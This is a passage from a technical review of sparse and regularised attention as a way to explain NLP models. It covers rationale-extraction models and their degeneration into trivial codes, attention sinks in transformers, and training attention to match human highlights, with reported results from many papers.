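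Treviso and Martins warn that CSRs are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, and the softmax and sparsemax rows involve different classifiers. In one of their examples, a lukewarm, negative film review contains the phrases "nothing brilliant" and "not a highly recommended movie". Both kinds of attention selected the same five words ("slow", "brilliant", "nothing", "recommended" and "good"), and both laypeople answered "positive". This counted as a failure for softmax, whose classifier had correctly labelled the review negative, but as a success for sparsemax, whose classifier had made the same mistake. A classifier can therefore have a higher CSR because it is easier to imitate, not because its attention is more informative.

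Comparing the layperson's answers with the correct labels avoids part of this problem. By that measure, sparsemax and softmax were within about one point of each other on four datasets, but sparsemax still led on SNLI, 74.8% to 71.0%.

An English-to-German translation experiment also showed no benefit from sparsity. The layperson predicted the translation system's next German word from the preceding German words and k English words. With one English word, the CSR was 62.6% for softmax attention, 62.2% for sparsemax and 35.2% for gradients.

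### Results with people

Treviso and Martins then replaced the trained layperson model with human annotators. Two annotators per dataset read messages for 200 texts from IMDb or SNLI, with each message shown as a shuffled cloud of words. The table compares their CSR with the trained model's on the same texts.

| Choice of words | IMDb, people | IMDb, model | SNLI, people | SNLI, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
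| Gradients | 73.5 | 84.5 | 65.8 | 72.5 |
| Erasure | 89.3 | 94.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 |
| Softmax attention | 89.3 | 93.0 | 72.0 | 76.5 |
| 1.5-entmax attention | 89.3 | 92.5 | 70.0 | 81.5 |
| Sparsemax attention | 89.0 | 89.5 | 68.3 | 88.0 |
| Explainer trained with the layperson | 96.8 | 98.5 | 58.0 | 93.5 |

The first five rows use five words for IMDb and four for SNLI. At these lengths, people did no better with sparse attention than with softmax. They did slightly worse with sparsemax on SNLI, but with only 200 texts, the four-point difference could easily be chance. The trained model did much better with sparsemax than with softmax on the same sentence pairs. A model trained on thousands of messages can learn which words an explainer tends to send with each label, while a person has to rely on what the words mean.

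The last row shows how large this gap can become. Treviso and Martins trained the explainer and the layperson together to maximise communication. People did very well with the explainer's IMDb messages, which averaged only 2.7 words, but on SNLI they were right only 58.0% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the trained layperson. The brevity of the messages does not explain this low accuracy, because human highlights, also averaging 2.8 words, let people recover the correct label for 83.3% of pairs.

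Treviso and Martins expected that such a pair might learn a trivial code, so they barred the explainer from using common function words and, by the end of training, gave it the classifier's label only 20% of the time. When they always gave it the label, the CSR on IMDb validation texts reached 99.92%, but the explainer kept reusing a small set of words, which suggests that it had come close to learning such a code.

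Later evidence is clearer for the usefulness of attention than for an advantage from sparsity. *Selective Sparsity for Explainability with Applications to Translation Quality Estimation* (Treviso, 2023) reported that attention-based methods often outperformed others at explaining models that estimate translation quality. Sparsity also helped, for example in identifying the relevant attention heads.

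### Words can be enough for a reader without being all the model used

These results are compatible with the finding by Meister and colleagues that sparse attention correlates no better with word importance than softmax attention does. The two tests measure different things, so an explanation can easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

Suppose a review contains "excellent", "superb" and "moving", and the classifier relies equally on all three. If attention selects only "excellent", the layperson will almost certainly answer "positive", so communication succeeds. But deleting "superb" would affect the classifier as much as deleting "excellent", so the attention weights are a poor guide to importance.

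A word can also be important without being informative. In "not bad", deleting "not" could reverse the prediction, but a reader who sees only "not" learns very little. Treviso and Martins similarly suggest that gradients give weak results because the words with the largest local effect on the output are not necessarily the most informative.

Contextualisation widens the gap further, because the classifier always processed the full text and only the layperson worked without the unselected words. Words with zero attention weight can still influence the prediction through the encoder, although Treviso and Martins describe selection by sparse attention as more faithful by construction. They also call communication success a criterion for plausibility, which better describes what the CSR measures.

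### Hiding the unselected words from the predictor

One way to prevent this influence is to remove the unselected words before the predicting network processes the text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced a model that does so. A selector network reads the full text and sets z_t to 1 for each word it selects and to 0 for the others. A separate predictor network receives only the selected words. Nobody tells the selector which words to choose. Training lowers the expected value of

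cost = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where ŷ is the prediction and y the correct value. The λ₁ term penalises the number of selected words. The λ₂ term penalises every switch between selected and unselected words, so it favours phrases over scattered words. In the film review, selecting "simply wonderful" costs 2λ₁ + λ₂, because the phrase ends the sentence and so needs only one switch. Selecting "drags" and "wonderful" costs 2λ₁ + 3λ₂.

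Unlike an L1 penalty on attention weights, the λ₁ term does produce sparsity, because the selector can choose any number of words.

Because each z_t is either 0 or 1, ordinary gradients cannot pass through the selection. Lei and colleagues instead sampled a few selections for each text and adjusted the selector to make those with low loss more likely. The resulting training signal is noisy. A text of 20 words has over a million possible selections, and *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) identifies this number as a cause of the method's high variance.

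Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews that rate several aspects, such as appearance and smell. They measured the share of selected words that fell in sentences about the right aspect. For appearance, the share was 96.3%, compared with 80.6% for the words with the highest attention weights, when each method selected 13 to 14% of the text. For palate, it was 80.2%, compared with 65.3%. These figures measure plausibility, since annotators had decided which sentences were relevant.

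### Setting a target selection rate

A developer who sets λ₁ by hand does not know how many words the model will select. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) lets the developer choose the selection rate instead, and training finds the penalty strength.

They first replaced the yes-or-no choice with a random number z_i between 0 and 1 that often equals exactly 0 or exactly 1. They drew a number from a distribution between 0 and 1, stretched the range slightly, for example to −0.1 to 1.1, and then set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With one simple setting of the distribution, a word gets exactly 0 with probability 0.16 and exactly 1 with probability 0.21. Gradients can pass through this procedure, and the expected number of selected words has an exact formula, Σ(1 − P(z_i = 0)).

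Let R be the expected share of words selected and r the target. The training problem is

max over λ, min over the model's parameters: L_task + λ(R − r)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty strength that changes during training. The model's parameters move to lower the expression, while λ moves to raise it. The gradient with respect to λ is R − r, so a simple update with step size η is

λ ← λ + η(R − r)

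Suppose the target is 10%, η is 2 and λ starts at 0. The shares below are invented to show how the update responds.

| Update | Share selected, R | R − r | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.56 |

While the model selects more than the 10% target, λ rises, which increases the penalty on longer selections. After the third update, the model selects less than the target, so λ falls a little. λ stops changing once the model selects exactly 10%. It can also become negative, which would reward the model for selecting more. Some circuit experiments use a similar method to hold a language model's loss at a target.

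On the beer reviews, the model selected exactly the requested 13% of the words for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. The share of selected words in the right sentences rose to 98.1% for appearance and 89.8% for palate. Bastings and colleagues also replaced the attention between the two sentences of SNLI pairs with these random numbers. With a target of 10%, 8.5% of the connections between words were nonzero, and accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.5%.

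When a method sets a target for the expected share of selected words, individual texts can exceed it. *SPECTRA* (2021) uses a hard limit instead, and notes that sparse attention offers no direct control over the length of the selection. *CREST* (2023) explains that a budget B allows at most Bn selected tokens, rounded up, in a text of n tokens. A 10% budget allows at most three words from a 25-word text.

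Hiding the unselected words from the classifier did not reliably produce better messages for people. In Treviso and Martins's IMDb test, people had a CSR of 79.0% with messages averaging 39 words from a model like that of Lei and colleagues, and 83.8% with messages averaging 24 words from the Bastings model. They had a CSR of 89.3% with five words from softmax attention. On SNLI, the Bastings model did better than any attention method, with a CSR of 79.3% and an average of 6.4 words. These comparisons are rough because both the classifiers and the message lengths differed.

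### Selecting nothing, everything or a code

An entropy penalty alone drives attention onto one word, but a penalty on the number of selected words is lowest when the selector chooses none. Bastings and colleagues tested the 2016 method on beer reviews with values such as λ₁ = 0.0003 for each selected word and λ₂ = 0.0006 for each switch between selected and unselected words. Selecting a five-word phrase in the middle of a review then adds 5 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0027 to the penalty. If the phrase reduces the squared error by less than this, the model does better by selecting nothing and always predicting the same rating.

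If the penalty is too weak, the selector can keep the whole text, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. Bastings and colleagues encountered this when they tried to use a Lagrange multiplier with the yes-or-no selections of the 2016 method. Training became unstable, and in some cases the model selected every word.

The most deceptive failure is one in which selection length and accuracy both look reasonable but the selected words explain nothing. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration. In its hypothetical example, a selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor can then classify every text correctly from the position of that single word, whatever the word is.

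*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a model that correctly labelled a beer's aroma as negative after selecting only a hyphen from the review. The review uses hyphens throughout as separators, so they are not evidence of a bad smell. Early in training, a selector may happen to choose hyphens more often in negative reviews. The predictor then learns to associate hyphens with negative labels, which rewards the selector for continuing to choose them in those reviews.

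The hyphen is a faithful explanation in the sense that the predictor received nothing else. But the selector processed the whole review and passed the answer to the predictor through its choice of the hyphen. Similarly, when attention collapsed onto "with", the visible word was a poor guide to the information that reached the classifier.

### Accurate predictions from meaningless selections

Liu and colleagues measured how badly such a code can damage the explanation. They first trained the selector to include or omit the first word according to the label, then trained it normally with the predictor on reviews of a beer's palate. The table compares the 2016 design with their own model, in which the selector and predictor share an encoder. It shows accuracy and the F1 score for agreement with human highlights, both in percent.

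| Accuracy of the initial code | 2016 design: accuracy | 2016 design: F1 | Shared encoder: accuracy | Shared encoder: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62–63% | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| 66–67% | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| 71% | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
| 76% | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

The 2016 design had an F1 of 65.5 and an accuracy of 90.0% without the misleading start. With the strongest code, F1 fell to 8.8, but accuracy fell only to 87.6%. The failure was hard to detect from accuracy, as with a strong entropy penalty, or from the share of text selected, which was 14.7%.

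Liu and colleagues caused this failure on purpose, but Yu and colleagues found signs of degeneration in ordinary training. They gave the selector a label predicted from the full text, which made a code easier to learn. On short passages about a beer's appearance, the predictor reached 87.0% accuracy from about eight selected words, compared with 87.1% from the full text. But a separate classifier reached 85.8% from only the unselected words, compared with 83.1% when the selection was random. The trained selector had therefore left out slightly more useful evidence than a random one.

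### Remedies and their limits

Yu and colleagues added a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words. Training penalises the selector unless this network's loss exceeds the predictor's by a set margin, so the selector has to include the useful evidence. In the experiment above, accuracy from the unselected words fell from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the predictor's accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. Treviso and Martins object that including all the evidence makes explanations longer and harder to read. A reader may need only one of three equally clear words of praise in a review.

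Liu and colleagues instead share one encoder between the selector, which reads full texts, and the predictor, which reads fragments. This makes it harder for the predictor to specialise in a code. They prove that such a model, if perfectly trained, gives the same output for every uninformative selection. Real models are not perfectly trained, and the F1 of 51.0 in the table shows that the protection is incomplete.

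*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) still rates the shared encoder as the strongest of several earlier remedies that give the model extra access to the full text, but it also cites an argument that some of those remedies cannot rule out degeneration. The hyphen example shows how spurious correlations could arise "in even clean datasets", as the paper's subtitle puts it. Hyphens may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector only passes them on from negative reviews, they predict the label perfectly.

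The difficulty persists in pretrained language models. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) analyses degeneration and the selection of meaningless words in these models, and proposes a training framework for them. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) has a small model learn both its selections and its predictions from a larger one. In one example, the small model misjudged a film review because of a negative remark about a television adaptation, but got the label right after learning from the larger model. The method seems most useful when a small selector and predictor struggle to learn from each other, but if the larger model had learned a code, the small model could presumably learn it too.

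Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, search for a mask over each text using an already trained classifier, instead of training a selector. The search favours a mask that shows as little text as possible while keeping the classifier's score for the label high on the visible words and low on the hidden ones. Because the classifier stays fixed, it cannot learn a code together with a selector. The search could still find fragments that produce a high score for strange reasons, so Brinner and Zarrieß add noise and encourage neighbouring words to have similar mask values.

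Showing an ordinary classifier only part of a text has the same weakness as leave-one-out. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) warns that isolating the selected words often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences that cause irregular behaviour.

*TEFM* (2026), which works with structured data, keeps a fixed share of the input features, such as 5 to 30%. It cannot pass gradients through the large language model whose predictions it explains, so it trains the selection against a small network that imitates that model. The selected features may therefore be enough for the small network but not for the language model.

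## Transformers: attention that concentrates by itself and attempts to regularise it

The bi-LSTM classifiers had a single attention layer, so a penalty changed the same weights a reader would see. A transformer has hundreds or thousands of sets of attention weights, and many of them concentrate on one token without any penalty. That token is usually a formatting marker or the first token of the text, so this kind of sparsity doesn't help explain the output.

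Researchers have also trained transformers to spread their attention more widely or to match human highlights. This sometimes improves the predictions, but it doesn't reliably make the attention weights more faithful.

### Choosing which weights to read

The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In every head, each token has its own set of weights over all the tokens, so a text of 20 tokens produces 12 × 12 × 20 = 2,880 sets. To shade the text by attention weight, a developer has to select one set or combine several.

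For classifiers, most researchers start from the CLS token, a marker that BERT places before the text. The final classification step uses only this token's vector, so its attention weights in the last layer seem the closest equivalent to a bi-LSTM's attention layer. Herrewijnen and colleagues averaged these weights over all heads. They also tried the top three heads and attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers to include indirect paths, but neither changed their results significantly. Other researchers regularise every head or only one.

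Last-layer attention is an obvious choice for explaining a transformer's predictions, but it can give a poor explanation. Ferreira and colleagues trained transformers on short film reviews from SST and compared several measures of word importance with the words that people had highlighted. Without regularisation, last-layer attention had an AUROC of 0.356 and attention rollout 0.279, both worse than chance. DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers, scored 0.575. On a set of longer film reviews, last-layer attention from the same models scored 0.700.

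### Attention sinks

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes an attention sink as disproportionate attention to a few uninformative tokens. In BERT, this attention often goes to the separator token, which marks the end of each text segment. In language models such as Llama, it usually goes to the first token, which is often a beginning-of-sequence marker.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how common attention sinks are in three Llama 3.1 models. For each head, they averaged the attention weight on the first token across all positions in a prompt, then counted the heads where this average was above 0.8.

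| Model | Attention heads | Heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

These percentages are shares of heads, not of attention. If 78% of heads give the first token a weight above 0.8, that token receives more than 0.78 × 0.8 = 62% of the attention averaged over all heads.

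A head like this looks very sparse. If it gives the first token 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 equally among 20 words, the effective number of tokens is 3.0, which suggests a highly selective head. If we leave out the first token and rescale the other weights, the effective number is 20, because the head weights all the words equally.

An entropy penalty could make this worse, because it would push more attention onto the sink in these heads. It could therefore reduce a transformer's average entropy without making any head more selective about words. Excluding markers from the entropy calculation would avoid part of this problem.

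### Why models learn sinks

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must always attend to something. If it has nothing useful to add at some position, it needs a token it can attend to harmlessly.

Barbero and colleagues found a clear example in Gemma 7B, another language model. One of its heads attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. A head multiplies each token's vector by a matrix to produce a value vector, then averages the value vectors using the attention weights. In the apostrophe head, the first token's value vector was the shortest, so attending to it changed very little.

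A token with a large weight can therefore contribute little. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector of length 0.1, while "wonderful" has a weight of 0.05 and a value vector of length 4. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.095 and "wonderful" one of length 0.2. Shading the tokens by weight would make the first token look 19 times as important as "wonderful", although it contributes less.

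Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, each sequence contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the beginning marker, and at every other position it must output zero. The proof shows that as the worst-case error of a one-layer softmax model approaches zero, the attention weight on the first token approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability as close to 1 as we like.

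If the model gave noticeable weight to ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be close to zero, but then the model could not output their average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer, at one position. A model can avoid the sink entirely by using ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero but does not force the weights to sum to 1.

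Ran-Milo notes that the proof also covers other normalisers, provided the sum of the weights stays above some fixed minimum and adding a token never raises another token's weight. Sparsemax and entmax meet both conditions, so replacing softmax with either would not remove the need for a sink on this task.

Barbero and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that sinks slow down contextualisation. In a deep model, repeatedly mixing information between tokens could make their vectors too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to the sink mix very little. In tests on Gemma 7B, changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the other tokens' vectors much more without the beginning marker.

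They also trained small models with about 120 million parameters. Those trained on texts of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, although all reached a similar loss. In another experiment, a model whose training texts always began with the marker developed sinks in 91% of its heads, this time counting any head with an average weight above 0.3. Removing the marker at test time eliminated nearly all the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed marker still had sinks in 65% of its heads, on whatever token came first.

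The first position is a natural place for a sink in a model that reads from left to right. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can attend to the first one, but the first token receives no information from later tokens. If the first token is a fixed marker, its vector is therefore the same for every text, and a high weight on it gives no information about the words.

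Researchers disagree about whether every sink is empty. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the view that the sink is a null position with the view that models store information there for later use. A fixed first marker in a left-to-right model can't store information about the text, but BERT's separator can, because it can draw on every word. *BOS Summary* (2026) also cites an analysis concluding that the sink in models that process images and text contains structured, global information. Even if a separator does store information, shading it would be as unhelpful to a reader as shading "with" in the e-SNLI example.

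### Entropy collapse is a training failure

In 2023, Zhai and colleagues described a different problem, entropy collapse. During training, attention scores can become so large that the entropy of some heads falls close to zero, and the training loss then oscillates or diverges. They prevented this by rescaling the model's weight matrices, which limits how fast the scores can grow.

Training can succeed even when attention entropy is low. Language models with strong attention sinks train normally, and the bi-LSTM classifiers whose attention collapsed onto a single word still labelled most texts correctly.

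### Spreading attention to reduce bias

Hate-speech classifiers often react to words such as "woman" or "Muslim" regardless of context, so they may label "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as hateful. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to prevent this by rewarding high entropy. They expected identity terms to dominate less if each token's vector drew on more of the sentence. Writing λ for their regularisation strength, the loss is

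L = L_task − λ Σ_ℓ H_ℓ

where H_ℓ is the average attention entropy of the tokens in layer ℓ. The minus sign makes this the opposite of a sparsity penalty. *Weigh Your Own Words* (2023), which used the same term in models that write replies to hate speech, also describes it as a penalty on low entropy.

As printed, the formula limits how much this entropy can vary. Attanasio and colleagues average the weights over a layer's heads and then apply a second softmax before calculating entropy. If one of 20 tokens has all the averaged weight, the second softmax turns the weights of 1 and 0 into about 0.125 and 0.046. The effective number of tokens is then 19.2, compared with 20 for perfectly even attention. The term still favours spreading attention, but λ must be fairly large for it to have much effect.

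The paper measures bias on artificial sentences built from templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___". The bias score in the table is an AUROC in percent, which measures how well the classifier separates hateful from harmless sentences that mention the same identity term. A score of 50 is chance level. The paper reports F1 instead of accuracy, and the table shows F1 on real texts, weighted by class size.

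| Dataset | Bias score, BERT | Bias score, with entropy term | F1, BERT | F1, with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | 71.0 | 80.1 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Misogyny, Italian | 47.3 | 48.6 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Tweets about several groups | 69.4 | 74.3 | 64.7 | 83.1 |

The English misogyny results are the most convincing. On the Italian data, both versions had a bias score slightly worse than chance. The large F1 gain in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because 88% of the test tweets are hateful and a classifier that labelled everything hateful would score about 82. On the artificial sentences for that dataset, half of which are hateful, weighted F1 fell from 50.2 to 40.1.

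The method's main practical advantage is that it needs no list of identity terms. A rival method that used such a list had a bias score of 78.1 on the English data, but only 68.6 after the researchers removed "woman" and "women" from the list.

Attanasio and colleagues did not test whether their method made attention a better explanation, and it could easily make attention a worse one, since it increases contextualisation. But their results suggest that concentrated attention isn't always desirable, even if it makes an explanation look clearer.

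### Changing the displayed attention without changing the evidence

Ferreira and colleagues trained attention on human highlights, as Nguyen and colleagues did with bi-LSTMs, but also checked whether the classifier came to rely more on the highlighted words.

They first added a penalty for any mismatch between the highlights and one chosen measure of word importance. The penalty made last-layer attention much more plausible but barely changed attention rollout, whose AUROC rose from 0.279 to 0.287. They then required the mismatch to stay near its lowest achievable level, using an adjustable penalty strength similar to the one Bastings and colleagues used to control selection rates.

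The table shows averages over 15 runs. The first two columns give agreement with highlights on SST. The last two give F1 on SST and on the longer film reviews, which the model had not seen in training.

| What the researchers trained to match highlights | AUROC of that measure | AUROC of DecompX | F1, SST | F1, longer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.575 | 0.944 | 0.910 |
| Last-layer attention, ordinary penalty | 0.786 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.931 |
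| Last-layer attention, strict limit | 0.876 | 0.568 | 0.945 | 0.906 |
| Attention rollout, strict limit | 0.891 | 0.813 | 0.911 | 0.896 |
| Gradients times input, strict limit | 0.815 | 0.648 | 0.916 | 0.758 |

Even the strict limit on last-layer attention did not make the classifier's use of words more plausible, as measured by DecompX. With the ordinary penalty, only the last layer's attention moved closer to the highlights. Earlier layers could still mix information from other words into the vectors that the last layer attended to.

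Attention rollout covers every layer, so the model could not match highlights by changing the last layer alone. The strict limit made the model rely more on the words that people chose and made all the other measures more plausible too, but it lowered F1 by more than 3 percentage points on SST.

These experiments trained attention to match highlights and did not use an entropy penalty. A sparsity penalty on the last layer probably has the same weakness, since the earlier layers could still move information between tokens.

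### Random words can help as much as highlights

Herrewijnen and colleagues asked whether human highlights improve predictions because they identify useful words. They fine-tuned BERT and DeBERTa, a related model, on film reviews (IMDb and SST), hate speech (HateXplain) and comments for or against a topic (VAST). They trained the attention of some models to match the highlights, and that of others to match the same number of random words, chosen from outside the highlights where possible. They also tested an entropy term and models with no regularisation, and used five formulas to measure the mismatch between attention and the target words.

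Random words often helped about as much as highlights. When BERT was trained on 500 IMDb reviews, F1 was 0.74 without regularisation. It ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 with highlights and from 0.80 to 0.92 with random words, depending on the formula. On Yelp reviews, the same models had an F1 of 0.53 without regularisation, and using Kullback–Leibler divergence as the mismatch raised this to 0.80 with highlights and 0.78 with random words. These are averages over only three runs, and the unregularised models varied a lot.

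Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the extra term acts as noise and prevents overfitting. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a model could only memorise them. Without regularisation, BERT began to overfit after about 100 training steps. With regularisation using either highlights or random words, it didn't converge, and the two loss curves looked alike. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that noise caused the gains on real labels.

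The benefit of highlights also varies between models. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested attention regularisation with four transformers and found that it could help on new topics, but not consistently across tasks or types of model.

Herrewijnen and colleagues then compared SHAP explanations with the highlights. On the full SST training set, one formula raised the AUROC of BERT's attention from 0.49 to 0.83, while SHAP's went from 0.64 to 0.61. On HateXplain, SHAP's AUROC for DeBERTa rose from 0.57 to 0.75 when the model trained on highlights, but it also rose to 0.74 when the model trained on random words, so teaching the model which words people had chosen can't explain much of the improvement.

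### Highlights and planted punctuation cues

Highlights did have a clear advantage when the training data contained a strong misleading cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues edited the punctuation in a quarter, half or three quarters of 500 IMDb reviews. They gave positive reviews exclamation marks and negative ones question marks, so a model could learn to predict the label from punctuation alone.

The table gives BERT's F1 on unedited reviews after training with the cue in three quarters of the texts. Without regularisation, F1 was 0.55.

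| Formula for the mismatch | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Attention outside the chosen words | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Order of chosen and other words | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Highlights did much better than random words with three of the five formulas, but they did not remove the models' reliance on punctuation. When the researchers reversed the punctuation cue, so that positive reviews had question marks, BERT's F1 was at most 0.01 with highlights. A larger λ improved results on reversed cues for models trained with the cue in half the texts. DeBERTa was less sensitive to the cue. With mean absolute error, its F1 on reversed cues was 0.37 after training on highlights, 0.20 with random words and 0.05 without regularisation, although results varied widely between runs.

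SHAP's agreement with highlights barely changed despite this improvement. For BERT with mean squared error, it was 0.54 without regularisation and 0.55 with it, while F1 on unedited reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83. One reason may be that punctuation marks are only a small share of the tokens in an IMDb review, which averages 489, so moving them down the ranking would hardly affect AUROC. An unchanged SHAP score is therefore weak evidence that the model still uses the same words.

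The entropy results are harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues say they use the entropy term from Attanasio and colleagues, which is intended to spread attention. But the printed formula adds entropy to the loss, so minimising the loss would concentrate attention. They also multiply each term by a balancing factor, which is negative for entropy in most settings. If the software used negative entropy, as Attanasio and colleagues did, a negative factor would again penalise entropy.

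It is therefore unclear whether they trained the model towards sparse or widely spread attention. With this term, BERT's F1 was 0.73 on 500 ordinary reviews and 0.57 with the strongest cue, close to that of the unregularised model. Until someone checks the code, these figures should not count as evidence for or against either kind of attention.

### High plausibility in a single head

For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen and colleagues trained one head in BERT's eighth layer to match the highlights in HateXplain. They evaluated both plausibility and faithfulness:

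- IoU F1 counts a selection as a match if it overlaps with the highlights by more than half of their combined length.
- Token F1 compares the selected words with the highlights one by one.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after removing the selected words, so higher is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in confidence when only the selected words remain, so lower is better.

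| Model | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary attention | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, attention supervised by Mathew and colleagues | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, one supervised head | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

The words selected by the supervised head matched human highlights much more closely. Of the words it selected, 94% were highlighted, but it selected only 58% of all highlighted words. Its AUPRC was slightly lower than ordinary BERT's, so the improvement came from better selection at the chosen cut-off, not a better overall ranking.

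The evidence for faithfulness is mixed. Sufficiency improved, and the negative score means the model was slightly more confident when given only the selected words. Comprehensiveness was slightly lower than with ordinary attention, so removing the selected words affected the prediction no more than before. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the explanations as more faithful.

Results on a Portuguese dataset give a stronger reason for doubt. Comprehensiveness was 0.454 for the supervised head, compared with 0.846 for SHAP and 0.909 for LIME, which also estimates each word's contribution by altering the text. All three used the same type of pretrained model, but the comparison is rough because the classifiers were trained differently and the methods may have selected different numbers of words.

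Eilertsen and colleagues got similar results from every head in layers 6 to 11, and classification F1 stayed fairly stable as they raised supervision strength from 0 to 100. They present this as a sign of robustness. The results also fit the findings of Ferreira and colleagues, because a developer could apparently make almost any of these heads look plausible without much effect on the predictions.

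## Circuit experiments on language models with sparse attention

The BERT experiments suggest that a developer can change which words an attention head highlights without much changing how the model reaches its answer. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used sparsity to explain answers by a route through the network instead of a list of words. They retrained language models to switch off more than 99% of the connections between tokens, and found that far fewer parts of the network accounted for an answer after retraining. The paper appeared in December 2025, and a 2026 revision added a model with 7 billion parameters. The results apply to the retrained models, and it is much less clear that they explain the original ones.

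### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit consists of the parts of a network, and the connections between them, that produce a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the parts are usually attention heads and MLPs. MLPs are the small networks in each layer that process each token separately.

A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI). A language model reads "Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to" and should continue with "John". To find the heads responsible, a researcher also runs the model on a second prompt in which John gives the ball, so the right answer is "Mary". Activation patching copies one head's output from the second run into the first and lets the rest of the computation continue. Let M be the model's score for "John" minus its score for "Mary". The head's importance is

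importance = M(normal run) − M(run with the swapped output)

If M is normally 4 and falls to 1 after the swap, the head's importance is 3. The importance of a head that only tracks punctuation would be near 0.

Researchers can patch a single connection in the same way, by changing only what one head receives from another. Because a model has so many connections, researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients instead of running each patch.

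*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Draye co-wrote, reports that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. The survey calls a circuit necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when everything outside it carries values from the second prompt.

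### A gate on every attention edge

In each attention head, token i has a query vector q_i and token j has a key vector k_j. Softmax turns the scores q_iᵀk_j / √m into attention weights α_ij, where m is the length of the vectors. Draye and colleagues added a gate A_ij to each attention edge. The gate is 1 (open) with probability σ(q_iᵀk_j) and 0 (closed) otherwise, where σ is the sigmoid function. With v_j for the value vector of token j, the head's output at token i is

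output_i = Σ_j A_ij α_ij v_j

The gates use the queries and keys that the model already has, so a developer can load an existing model's parameters unchanged.

Suppose a token can attend to three others and the vectors have length 64, as in GPT-2.

| Token | q_iᵀk_j | Softmax weight | Probability of an open gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.475 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.327 | 0.500 |
| 3 | −4 | 0.198 | 0.018 |

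Softmax alone would give the third token a fifth of the weight, but its gate is almost always closed. If only the first gate opens, the head outputs 0.475v₁. The head does not scale the remaining weight back up to 1, and it outputs zero if all its gates are closed.

The penalty is the expected number of open gates, Σσ(q_iᵀk_j), which is 1.47 here. It pushes every gate towards closing, including the most open one, whereas an entropy penalty favours the token with the largest weight. Only the language-model loss can keep a gate open, so without it the penalty would remove every edge, much as a penalty on selected words favours selecting none.

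Because a head can output zero, it also needs an attention sink less. In the original GPT-2, attention to the beginning marker stayed high through the later layers. In the gated version, it dropped sharply after the first three layers and was about zero from the sixth layer onward. This fits Ran-Milo's proof, in which the sink became unnecessary once the weights no longer had to sum to 1.

### Holding the loss at a target

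Draye and colleagues did not choose a penalty strength by hand. They set a target τ for the loss on next-token prediction and asked training to find the fewest edges that meet it:

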